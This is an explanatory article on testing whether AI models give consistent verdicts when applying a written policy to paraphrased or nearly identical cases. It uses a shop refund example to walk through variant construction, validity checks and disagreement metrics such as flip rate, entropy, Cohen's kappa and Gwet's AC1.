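# Measuring whether AI models apply a written policy consistently to reworded and nearly identical cases

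## What it means for a model to apply a rule consistently

A language model applies a written rule consistently when it gives the same verdict to cases that the rule does not distinguish. Organisations now use models for decisions that clerks, moderators and reviewers used to make, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules, whether a customer should get a refund, or whether another model's answer complies with a written principle. The model receives a policy (one or more written rules) and a case (the post, request or answer to be judged), and returns a verdict such as remove or keep, approve or deny. To test consistency, researchers alter the case or the instructions and compare the model's verdict on the altered version, called a variant, with its verdict on the original.

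### Policy and case in, verdict out

A language model is a program that writes one word at a time. It computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and then picks one. The text it starts from is called the prompt. For a model handling refund requests, the prompt would contain some instructions, the shop's policy and the customer's request. A setting called temperature controls how the model picks words. At zero it always picks the most probable word, and at a high temperature it often picks a less probable one.

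Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make its verdicts perfectly repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which vary with how busy the server is, can change the outcome of a close choice. The reasoning models in the study, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had no temperature setting that users could change.

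Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a minimal version of the decision task in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a numbered list of refund or claims criteria and a short fact sheet about one customer, then asked them to apply the criteria to the facts and answer APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason.

Content moderation often relies on a guard model, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Many guard models never see a policy. Their developers label thousands of texts under the policy, and the model learns the boundary from those labels, so changing the rule requires training the model again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer kind of guard model, which takes the policy text and the content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A tester can reword both the policy and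 the case for this kind of model, but only the case for the older kind. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model that reads the policy.

A language model can also judge another model's work. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examines the form of judging closest to rule application, in which the judge reads a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answers safe or unsafe. Other judges pick the better of two answers or give a score. Much of the evidence on consistency comes from these other judges, and it applies only roughly to approve-or-deny decisions, since a score out of 100 can vary far more than a yes or no.

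### A refund on day 16

The running example is an invented shop whose policy reads, "We refund unused goods within 14 days of purchase. Staff may make exceptions for good reason." A customer writes, "I bought a red kettle 16 days ago and haven't used it. I was in hospital last week and couldn't come in sooner. Can I have my money back?"

The customer missed the deadline for a reason that many people would call good. The policy allows but does not require an exception, so approving the request and denying it both comply with the policy. Four changes to this request cover most of what researchers test.

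| Alteration | What changes | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the case | "Could you refund a red kettle? It's unused, but I purchased it 16 days ago; a hospital stay last week kept me from coming earlier." | Stay the same |
| Reformatted instructions | The policy appears as two bullet points instead of a paragraph | Stay the same |
| Irrelevant fact | The kettle is blue | Stay the same |
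| Decisive fact | The customer bought the kettle 12 days ago | Become approve, if it was deny |

A paraphrase has different wording and the same meaning. The blue kettle and the day-12 purchase are near-duplicates of the original: they match it except for one detail. Only the day-12 purchase is a decisive change, because it moves the customer from asking a favour to claiming something the policy promises. (Making good variants is a craft of its own. A careless paraphrase can easily drop the hospital.)

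In the last row, approving the day-12 request is correct, but the tester learns little from it if the model also approved the day-16 request, because a model that ignored dates would give the same two verdicts. The tester would then want a change that weakens the customer's case, such as deleting the hospital stay and leaving the customer with no reason at all.

The day-16 request may also be a borderline case, meaning one that the model sometimes approves and sometimes refuses. Yao and colleagues tested a similar case based on a real policy. The online game shop Steam promises a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours, and it reviews other requests at its discretion. In the test case, a customer asked on day 9 with three hours played, after an update had removed the online mode advertised on the shop page. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash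 approved this request in one of six tries.

Whether a case is borderline depends on the model as much as on the case. Yao and colleagues had a person write 310 requests meant as close calls under nine public policies, then ran each through DeepSeek four times. DeepSeek gave inconsistent decisions on only 65 of them. GPT-5.6 Luna then decided 45 of those 65 the same way in all six runs. So a request that seems borderline to a person, or that one model decides inconsistently, may get the same answer every time from another model.

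### Three kinds of agreement

"Is the model consistent?" can mean at least three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The narrowest sense of consistency is whether a model gives the same judgment when it receives exactly the same input again. Disagreement between such runs is repeat-run noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3, judging the same material three times on one standard test set, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better, for 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the runs departed from the majority verdict. The rate varied widely by question. On the typical question only about 5% of runs departed, but on 28% of questions more than a fifth did. The design raised the average by pairing answers that were deliberately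 close in quality and by varying their order from run to run, so some of the disagreement may come from the order rather than from pure repetition.

Newer models still have this problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of customer-service and general-assistant tasks. They found that models able to solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Those tasks involve many steps, so two runs have more chances to diverge than in a single refund decision.

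A wider notion of consistency is agreement across variants, where the same model reaches the same verdict on the original request and a paraphrase, or under a policy written as a paragraph and as bullet points. Repeating the input cannot reveal a failure of this kind. A model might approve the kettle refund every time in the customer's first wording and deny it every time in the second, and a test for repeat-run noise would detect no problem. Noise still affects the comparison, because if a model sometimes reverses itself on identical input, some of its reversals after a paraphrase would have happened anyway. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the identical prompt three times to get a baseline, and attributed only the changes above that baseline to the rewording. Yagubyan compared majority verdicts over 20 runs per wording, which averages out much of the noise, and still saw the majority change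 in a quarter of the tested cases when an equivalent prompt replaced the original.

Agreement between different models is separate from the consistency of each one. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the questions, although they came from the same company. Such disagreement need not mean that either model is erratic. One might always accept illness as a good reason for a late return, and the other might never accept it. The disagreement still matters to a shop that replaces one model with another, or sends half its requests to each, because customers with the same story will get different answers.

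### Consistency is not accuracy

A model that denies every request is perfectly consistent but useless. It passes any test made of paraphrases, reformatted instructions and irrelevant facts. Weng and colleagues make the same point about judges that ignore the policy, since rewording the policy cannot change their verdicts. They therefore pair each test of stability with a test of response, in which the rule becomes stricter or more lenient and the verdicts should change accordingly. In the refund example, the day-12 request serves as the test of response.

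A model can score answers consistently and still disagree with human judgment. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, at 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect correlation. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed with one another almost completely, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the weak correlations.

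A model can also be right on average while treating like cases differently. Suppose the shop receives 100 requests inside the deadline, 90 for unused goods and 10 for used ones. One model approves them all, so it gets 90 right and treats identical claims alike. Another model correctly denies the 10 requests for used goods but also denies 10 of the 90 valid requests at random. It has the same accuracy as the first model, but it denied ten people whose claims were as good as those of the eighty it approved.

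Psychologists who study human judgment call the average error bias and the unwanted scatter noise. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, use a bathroom scale to explain the difference: a scale that always reads four pounds light is biased, and one that gives two readings when you step on it twice is noisy. For numerical judgments the two add up in a simple way, which Kahneman stated in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

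$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

If two customers return identical scratched kettles that each merit a £20 partial refund, and one gets £15 and the other £25, both get the wrong amount. The bias is zero because the refunds average £20, but the noise is £5 and the mean squared error is 25.

Noise can be measured without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to shots at a target after someone has erased the bull's-eye, when the scatter is still visible. Likewise, if a model approves a case in one wording and denies it in a paraphrase, the model has been inconsistent, whichever verdict was better. To test a decisive change, however, someone has to read the policy and work out what it requires.

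### Why like treatment matters, and where a rule leaves room

The demand to treat like cases alike goes back to Aristotle, and philosophers disagree about its basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001), some consider it a requirement of rationality, because treating equal cases unequally without a reason is inconsistent. Others consider it a requirement of justice, because the decision-maker must be able to justify the difference to the people it affects. A shop could hardly justify refusing the second customer a refund because the request mentioned the hospital in its last clause instead of its second sentence.

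As Schauer stresses in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the maxim is close to empty until someone supplies a criterion of likeness, because any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others. A written policy supplies most of that criterion. The shop's policy mentions the date of purchase and whether the goods are unused, but not colour, so a red kettle and a blue one count as like cases, while day 12 and day 16 do not.

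Uneven treatment can harm a person even when each verdict is defensible on its own. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) imagines two armed robbers whose crimes match in every relevant respect. Any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be fair, and the first robber gets 10 years and the second 12. The second can't call 12 years excessive, but has grounds to suspect prejudice. Where people plan around past decisions, a sudden departure also frustrates expectations they were entitled to form. Inconsistency can also lose a business customers. Kahneman and colleagues describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application file to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes, and went to a competitor.

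The human staff in that story are the realistic comparison for a model. Executives at two financial firms expected their professionals to differ by 5% to 10% when valuing the same case, but Kahneman and colleagues measured average differences of 48% and 60%. *How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports that claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims at an insurance company differed by a median of 43%. These figures are differences between amounts of money set by different people, so they can't be compared with a rate of reversed yes-or-no verdicts. They do show that using human staff instead of an inconsistent model wouldn't guarantee consistency.

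The rule's wording leaves room for some disagreement. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call a term ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Good reason" is ambiguous in this sense because it could mean a reason for being late or a reason for not wanting the kettle. It is also vague, because even if it means a reason for being late, the rule doesn't specify how serious an illness must be. Drafters often leave such gaps on purpose. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trade-off between rigid rules, which are clear but adapt badly, and open standards, which can cover unforeseen situations but lead to more dispute about what they mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also worry that when a model always settles on one reading of a contested term, its consistency may look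 like a strength but hide a choice that people should have debated.

Marmor goes further and defends some unevenness. Where the reasons leave a choice open, two courts can decide differently without either being wrong, and variety lets a legal system try out both options and suit different communities. This defence applies poorly to a model that reverses its decision after a paraphrase. Marmor says that experimenting with decisions is pointless unless someone monitors the effects, and nobody is running an experiment when a verdict depends on bullet points. Discretion can explain why two models, or two clerks, disagree about the hospital stay. It is a much weaker excuse for one model that approves the request in one wording and denies it in another, because the policy does not distinguish between the wordings.

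How much a changed verdict counts against a model therefore depends on the case. The policy settles the matter on day 12, so if the model reverses itself there, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. A reversal on day 16 may partly reflect uncertainty about what a good reason is. Weng and colleagues use human labels to separate the two kinds of case. They treat some instability as legitimate when the strict and lenient labels for a case differ, but when the labels agree, they count any change of verdict after an equivalent rewrite as a failure of the judge.

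## Building the test cases: rewordings, format changes and small changes of fact

A changed verdict is evidence against a model only if the tester knows what the policy requires in both versions of the case. Before querying the model, the tester therefore picks a base case, lists the facts that decide it under the policy, and writes variants that either keep those facts the same or change one of them.

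The shop's policy lets staff approve or deny the kettle request, so a tester can't say that a weaker excuse must lead to a denial. Suppose that, for the test, the manager replaces the policy with one firmer sentence: "We refund unused goods within 14 days of purchase, or later if the customer could not come in sooner." The shop takes customers at their word, so the day-16 request now has a correct verdict, which is to approve it. That verdict depends on whether the kettle is unused, when the customer bought it, and whether the customer could have come in sooner. The hospital itself doesn't matter, since a flood that kept the customer away would lead to the same verdict.

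### Tests where the verdict should stay and tests where it should change

The method comes from software engineering. Some programs compute results that nobody can easily check, which testers call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of a 1998 report, proposed getting around this by building new tests from those the program has apparently passed. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 1,739 can still check that a squaring program returns the same number for −1,739.

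Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here $x_1$ is the base case, $x_2$ is the variant, and $f$ is the model's output. If the two inputs are related in one specified way, the two outputs must be related in another. For the kettle, one such rule is that if $x_2$ paraphrases $x_1$, the verdicts must match. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such rules for language software from 44 papers. The rules most often require the output to stay the same, and next most often require it to differ.

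The usual names for the two kinds of test come from CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy* and based partly on metamorphic testing. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should matter and checks that the output moves in a stated way. Ribeiro and colleagues tried both on tools that rate how positive a text is. Google's tool changed its rating in 20.8% of the invariance tests that swapped one place name for another in a tweet to an airline. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" shouldn't make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of tests of the same tool.

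The insult test checks only that the rating does not rise. This weaker expectation is useful when a policy leaves staff some discretion. Under the shop's original policy, a tester who weakens the customer's excuse can insist only that the model not become more likely to pay, because the policy doesn't require a denial.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests models on contrast sets, which are groups of near-duplicates in which small edits, made by someone who knows the task, typically change the correct answer. In one example, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked", and replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. The strictest score gives credit only if the model is right on every member of the set, so a model can't get credit by ignoring the edits. Models did worse on the contrast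 sets than on the original tests, by as much as 25% in some cases. Gardner and colleagues point out that a model that fails a contrast set has drawn the line between answers in the wrong place, but a model that passes may still get other similar cases wrong.

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tests content moderation software on toxic messages altered so that a human reader would still see at once that they are toxic. The software should therefore still flag them. To keep the alterations realistic, three annotators read 2,000 messages from real platforms and found 121 toxic ones whose writers had disguised them on purpose. Error rates reached 83.9% for Google's commercial product. These tests measure resistance to deliberate evasion, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an honest user picks different words. Also, because every test message should be flagged, a filter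 that flagged everything would pass.

### Ways of making variants

The most controlled method is to use a template, a sentence with slots to fill, such as "I bought a {ITEM} {NUMBER} days ago and haven't used it." Five items, four numbers of days and three excuses added at the end would give 60 requests, and the tester would know exactly which words differ between any two. To fill slots faster, Ribeiro and colleagues had a language model suggest words, which a person could then sort into lists. However, requests made from a template all sound alike, and changing the word in a slot can also change the facts in a way the tester didn't intend. "Haven't used it" doesn't mean quite the same thing for a box of chocolates as it does for a kettle.

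Asking a language model for paraphrases gives more variety but less control. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a one-line prompt that asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases that kept the original meaning and contained no negations. Banning negations makes sense for many texts, because a misplaced "not" reverses the meaning, but it would be awkward for the kettle request, which contains "haven't used it" and "couldn't come in". A model avoiding these phrases might replace "haven't used it" with "brand new", which is a slightly different claim.

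Paraphrasing the instructions is riskier than paraphrasing a case, because nearly every phrase of a policy may be a condition. "Within 14 days" can become "within two weeks", but "in about two weeks" would loosen the deadline. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested reworded labelling instructions. The researchers told OpenAI's o3 to add no new information and to keep the permitted answers unchanged, then reviewed the results by hand.

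Models also refuse to paraphrase some texts. In *On Robustness and Reliability*, GPT-4o mini declined to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 exam-style questions, usually because of explicit language. Losing so few questions hardly matters for an exam benchmark, but someone testing a content moderation policy needs the explicit texts.

Back-translation avoids the refusals. Software translates the text into another language and then back into English, which usually changes the wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, chose languages far from English and kept a result only if its similarity to the original fell within a set range. Nobody chooses the new wording, so it doesn't reflect the tester's own habits. But translation can also lose distinctions in meaning. In Chinese, a single character separates "couldn't come" from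 "didn't come", and a translation can easily drop it.

None of these automatic methods is much use for decisive changes. Gardner and colleagues argue that software that could reliably change a case's correct answer would already have to be able to do the task being tested. They recommend using machines for the rewordings and people for the edits that change the answer. On many of their datasets, about one person-week was enough to produce roughly 1,000 good edits of this kind.

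The remaining variants change the instructions around the case. A script can easily change the layout without changing the words, for example by turning a paragraph into bullet points or adding blank lines. But layout can change what a rule covers. If the shop's sentence becomes two bullets, "We refund unused goods within 14 days of purchase" and "We refund later if the customer could not come in sooner", the second no longer mentions unused goods, so a customer who was in hospital could claim a late refund on a well-used kettle. Putting "We refund unused goods" above both bullets solves the problem.

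A model may favour whichever answer is listed first. To check for this, the tester asks for "APPROVE or DENY" in one version and "DENY or APPROVE" in the other, and keeps everything else fixed.

Question form is harder to isolate. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains that a "yes" combines three things: the verdict, a preference for the word "yes", and the position of "yes" in the list of options. In 1.35 million trials with ten leading models, the bias took different forms in different models, whereas earlier models had shown a simpler pattern. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) turned English questions with options A and B into yes/no questions, and answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Models favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. So a tester who changes "APPROVE or DENY" to "yes or no"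 should also ask the reverse question, "Should the shop refuse?", to see whether the model keeps the same verdict or repeats the same word.

A new version of the question may also ask something different. "Does the policy entitle this customer to a refund?" and "Would a refund be fair?" can have different correct answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) shows how to separate the effects of the question from those of the case by pairing each of 138 insurance disputes with all nine versions of the question, for 1,242 combinations. If one version produces more refusals of cover across all the disputes, the difference comes from the question.

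### Ten variants of one refund request

The base request is the customer's original message about the red kettle, including the words "haven't used it" and "couldn't come in sooner". Under the firmer policy, the correct verdict is approve.

| | Method | Variant | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template | "I bought a red toaster 16 days ago…" | Approve |
| 2 | Model's paraphrase | "Could I return a red kettle that I purchased 16 days ago? It is unused. I was in hospital last week and was unable to come in earlier." | Approve |
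| 3 | Back-translation | "16 days ago I have bought a red kettle and I have not used it. Last week I was in the hospital and could not come earlier. Can I get the money back?" | Approve |
| 4 | Rewriting by hand in a customer's style | "hi got a red kettle 16 days ago, not used it. was in hosp last wk couldnt get in sooner. can i get my money back" | Approve |
| 5 | Layout | Policy as a heading, "We refund unused goods", with two bullets | Approve |
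| 6 | Option order | "Answer DENY or APPROVE" | Approve |
| 7 | Question form | "Should the shop refuse this refund? Answer yes or no." | Approve (so the answer is "no") |
| 8 | Change of fact | "…and have used it twice" | Deny |
| 9 | Change of fact | The sentence about the hospital is missing | Deny |
| 10 | Apparent paraphrase | "I was in hospital last week and didn't come in sooner." | Deny |

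The tester should settle the list before seeing any verdicts. Gardner and colleagues warn that someone who watches a model's answers while editing will gradually tailor the cases to that model's quirks, which makes the set a poor test of other models.

### When a paraphrase changes a fact

Variant 10 differs from the base request by one word, but the change removes the customer's claim that something prevented an earlier visit. The customer still mentions a hospital stay and a late return, but doesn't say that one caused the other. Many readers would accept the variant as a paraphrase, even though the policy makes an exception only for customers who *could not* come in sooner.

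The main threat to any study built on rewording is that the tester mistakes a variant for a paraphrase when it changes a fact that matters under the policy. The tester will then judge a careful model inconsistent for approving the base request and denying the variant, and judge a careless model reliable because it missed the difference.

Faulty alterations to test cases are common. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models, examined 967 of the apparent failures by hand, and found that only 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty alteration, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 44% of the test cases from leading automatic methods had a changed meaning or broken grammar. Free-text answers cause further errors because the tester needs software to decide whether two answers agree,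 and as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) observes, the similarity score then becomes part of the test. Approve-or-deny verdicts avoid this second problem.

Rerunning a test doesn't reveal whether its variant is faulty. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failing tests until each had run ten times, 46% of the false alarms from faulty alterations failed every time, compared with 21% of the real failures. A changed fact stays in the text on every run, so a verdict that consistently differs from the verdict on the original text may be a sign of a faulty paraphrase.

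Human checking works better when checkers are asked whether the policy requires the same verdict for both requests. If asked only whether the requests mean the same thing, they may well accept variant 10. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar criterion, counting a rewording as faithful if the correct answer is unchanged. In a stricter procedure, the checker reads only the variant and fills in a short form: used or unused, how many days, able to come sooner or not. Any entry that differs from the form for the base case disqualifies the paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues also included some deliberately bad paraphrases to check that their annotators were using the whole rating scale.

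The checkers need to know the rule well. Gardner and colleagues prefer to have a dataset's authors make the edits rather than hired crowd workers. For the same reason, the shop's manager is a better judge of the phrase "didn't come" than a crowd worker.

With thousands of variants, most researchers hand at least part of the checking to a model. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write paraphrases and to reject those that changed the meaning. They tested it as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% were equivalent by the human ratings, compared with only about a quarter of all the pairs. It wrongly accepted roughly one in ten of the non-equivalent pairs, but many of those were plainly different sentences, and a paraphrase in which one word has changed the meaning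 is harder to catch. Accepting only the judge's most confident answers raised the share of correct acceptances to 92% but discarded more than nine in ten of the equivalent pairs.

Some of the paraphrases that Pinneri and Louizos print change the original's meaning. One pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still allows entry to anyone with permission.

Such errors are hard to find when one model both writes and checks the test cases. A model that offers "didn't come" as a paraphrase of "couldn't come" may well accept the pair as equivalent when it checks them. The problem is worse if the same model is also under test, because it may give both texts the same verdict, and then the mistake won't show up in the results. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a risk of this kind of bias, since Hermes 2 wrote their more complex variants and was one of the three models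 they tested. Zhou, Yao and colleagues kept the roles further apart by using a judge from a company whose models they weren't testing. A separate judge helps, but two models can miss the same errors, so people still need to read a sample.

The sample should include pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. Checking only the changed verdicts removes bad variants that count against the model but leaves in those that count in its favor.

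### Tidy paraphrases and untidy customers

A model-written paraphrase can preserve every fact and still make a poor test, because models write more neatly than customers do. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o hardly hurt most models' performance, and suggested that their standardised language might have made the questions easier.

The best evidence on how models' messages differ from people's comes from studies of simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The models were more uniform and cooperative, and they tended to give all their information at the start. AI agents succeeded more often when serving the models than when serving people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that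 39.2% of simulated customers' turns contained words such as "please" and "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real customers' turns. According to *TRACER* (2026), real customers' messages commonly contain typos, fillers and unfinished sentences, which model-written messages often lack.

These models were inventing a customer's side of a conversation, which is a looser task than rewording one message, and none of the three comparisons measured how often a verdict changes. But they do suggest that if a model's decisions are steadier on clean prose, a test made only of variants like number 2 will understate how inconsistently the model judges messages from the public.

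For this reason, real messages with names removed make the best base cases, and every set should include a few variants in the style of number 4. Instructions to the paraphrasing model may also help. *Lost in Simulation* found that telling simulated customers to be less polite narrowed the gap for some groups. A script can add typing errors too, but its output needs the same checking as a paraphrase. For example, dropping one digit could change day 16 to day 6, when the customer wouldn't need an excuse.

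## Turning disagreement into numbers

Suppose the tester writes ten variants of the day-16 kettle request without changing the deciding facts, and the model approves eight and denies two. This split scores 0.2, 0.32, 0.72 or 1, depending on the measure, and researchers use all four measures.

### Scoring an eight-to-two split

The flip rate is the share of variants that get a different verdict from the original request. Suppose a model approves eight of ten variants and denies two. The flip rate is 20% if the model approved the original and 80% if it denied it. The result therefore depends on the single verdict on the original, which may have been a fluke.

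The tester can avoid this by counting the verdicts that differ from the most common one, regardless of the verdict on the original. That gives a minority share of 20%. Yagubyan confusingly calls this measure the flip rate. With two possible verdicts, the minority share can't exceed 50%. It reached 56% on one of Yagubyan's questions only because the judge could also declare a tie.

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn judgments differ. If the model approves a share $a$ of the variants, it is

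$$D = 1 - a^2 - (1-a)^2 = 2a(1-a)$$

which here is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. So two customers who tell this story in randomly chosen wordings have about a one-in-three chance of getting different answers. The formula draws with replacement, meaning that both customers may happen to use the same variant. If they must use different ones, 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 0.36. The second figure is the better estimate if the ten variants stand for all the wordings that customers might use.

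Entropy measures how evenly the verdicts split:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of variants that received verdict $v$. The eight-to-two split has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Entropy is zero when all the verdicts agree, 1 bit for an even split between two verdicts, and 1.58 bits for an even split among three. The same formula also measures disagreement among several models that interpret the same rule.

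| Verdicts on ten variants | Minority share | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

These measures rank the splits in the same order, so the choice between them matters mainly when the tester averages over many cases. Suppose one model splits 9 to 1 on every case, while another splits 5 to 5 on a fifth of the cases and gives the same answer every time on the rest. Both have an average minority share of 0.10. But the first model's average pairwise disagreement is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the second, and its average entropy is more than twice as high. A tester who uses entropy will therefore penalize a model relatively heavily for being slightly inconsistent on every case.

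### Counting any flip at all

The score of 1 comes from a cruder measure, which records only whether at least one variant changed the verdict. Averaged over many cases, this gives an any-flip rate, and it grows with the number of variants. If each variant has a chance $f$ of changing the verdict, and the variants are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ variants does so is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

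If each variant of a case has an independent 5% chance of changing the model's decision, the chance that at least one variant changes it is 40% with ten variants and 64% with twenty. So a study that reports a 5% rate per variant and a study that reports a 40% rate for at least one change among ten variants may have tested equally consistent models.

Real variants are rarely independent, since a borderline request may flip on several of them and a clear one on none. Suppose 5% of cases flip on each variant. If the same cases flip every time, the any-flip rate stays at 5% however many variants the tester writes. If no case flips on more than one variant, ten variants give an any-flip rate of 50%. A reader can't work out either the per-variant rate or the any-flip rate from the other without the individual verdicts, so a study should report both.

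The per-variant rate and the any-flip rate are also relevant to different risks. An ordinary customer writes once, so the per-variant rate describes the risk that they lose a refund because of how they happened to word the request. A customer who can reword and resubmit a refused request needs only one approval, so the any-flip rate is more relevant in that case.

### When denials are rare

The raw disagreement rate can be low just because one verdict is rare. Suppose the model judges 100 requests in their original wording and again in a paraphrase, and denies five each time. Even if the two sets of denials don't overlap at all, the verdicts differ on only 10% of the requests.

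| | Paraphrase denied | Paraphrase approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Original denied** | 1 | 4 |
| **Original approved** | 4 | 91 |

The flip rate for this paraphrase is 8%, which is high given that the model denied only five of the 100 customers in each version. With so few denials, the flip rate could not exceed 10%, and a model that denied 5% of requests at random would flip 9.5% of the time. Of the nine customers who were denied at least once, only one was denied in both wordings.

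Chance-corrected measures try to allow for this. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two sets of verdicts would reach by luck, given how often each uses each verdict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two unrelated sets of verdicts that each approve 95% of requests would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Kappa doesn't apply to ten verdicts on one kettle, because the tester needs a whole set of cases to estimate how often the two versions would agree by chance.

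The correction for chance can be large. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that people had ranked. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Chance may not explain all of that gap, because the raw figures leave out comparisons that people called ties, and the kappas may include them.

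Kappa also has a well-known weakness, which is that it can be 0 even when two raters agree on most cases, if one answer is rare. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), pairs of clinicians interviewed patients for personality disorders. One pair saw ten patients and agreed on nine of them for one disorder. One clinician had diagnosed nobody and the other had diagnosed one patient, so kappa was 0, meaning their agreement was no better than chance. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked labels that a model had given to social media posts about AI harms. Kappa was 0.000 on tasks where one of them never used the rarer answer, although they agreed on most items.

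Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, $p_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of denials in the two versions. Gwet reasons that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify a case, so most agreement on easy cases is real. For the clinicians above, AC1 was 0.89. For the 100 refund requests, $q$ is 0.05, $p_e$ is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91.

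So the same table gives a kappa of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.91. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, recommend AC1 because it stays close to raw agreement when a condition is rare. That is a drawback for a policy with rare denials, because raw agreement was already misleading. Kappa gives the better warning here, though with so few denials, changing one or two verdicts would move it a lot. It is safest to report the four counts along with either coefficient. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also notes that the usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial" for values from 0.61 to 0.80, don't carry over to AC1.

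### The same question, twenty times

Some of the verdicts that change after a paraphrase would also have changed if the model had simply been given the original wording again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often this happens on 500 hard legal questions. They started from decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Three other models were then asked which party should win, 20 times per question, with identical text and the temperature set to zero.

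A question counted as unstable for a model if the model's 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. On a subset of 50 questions, o1 was unstable on only 14 (28%), even though its temperature is fixed at 1, which should make its answers vary more.

These are any-flip rates over 20 runs, so they are higher than the chance that a single answer is unusual. A question on which each answer has a 5% chance of going the other way would count as unstable 64% of the time with 20 runs, but only 14% with three. On many of the questions where GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable, nearly all the answers agreed.

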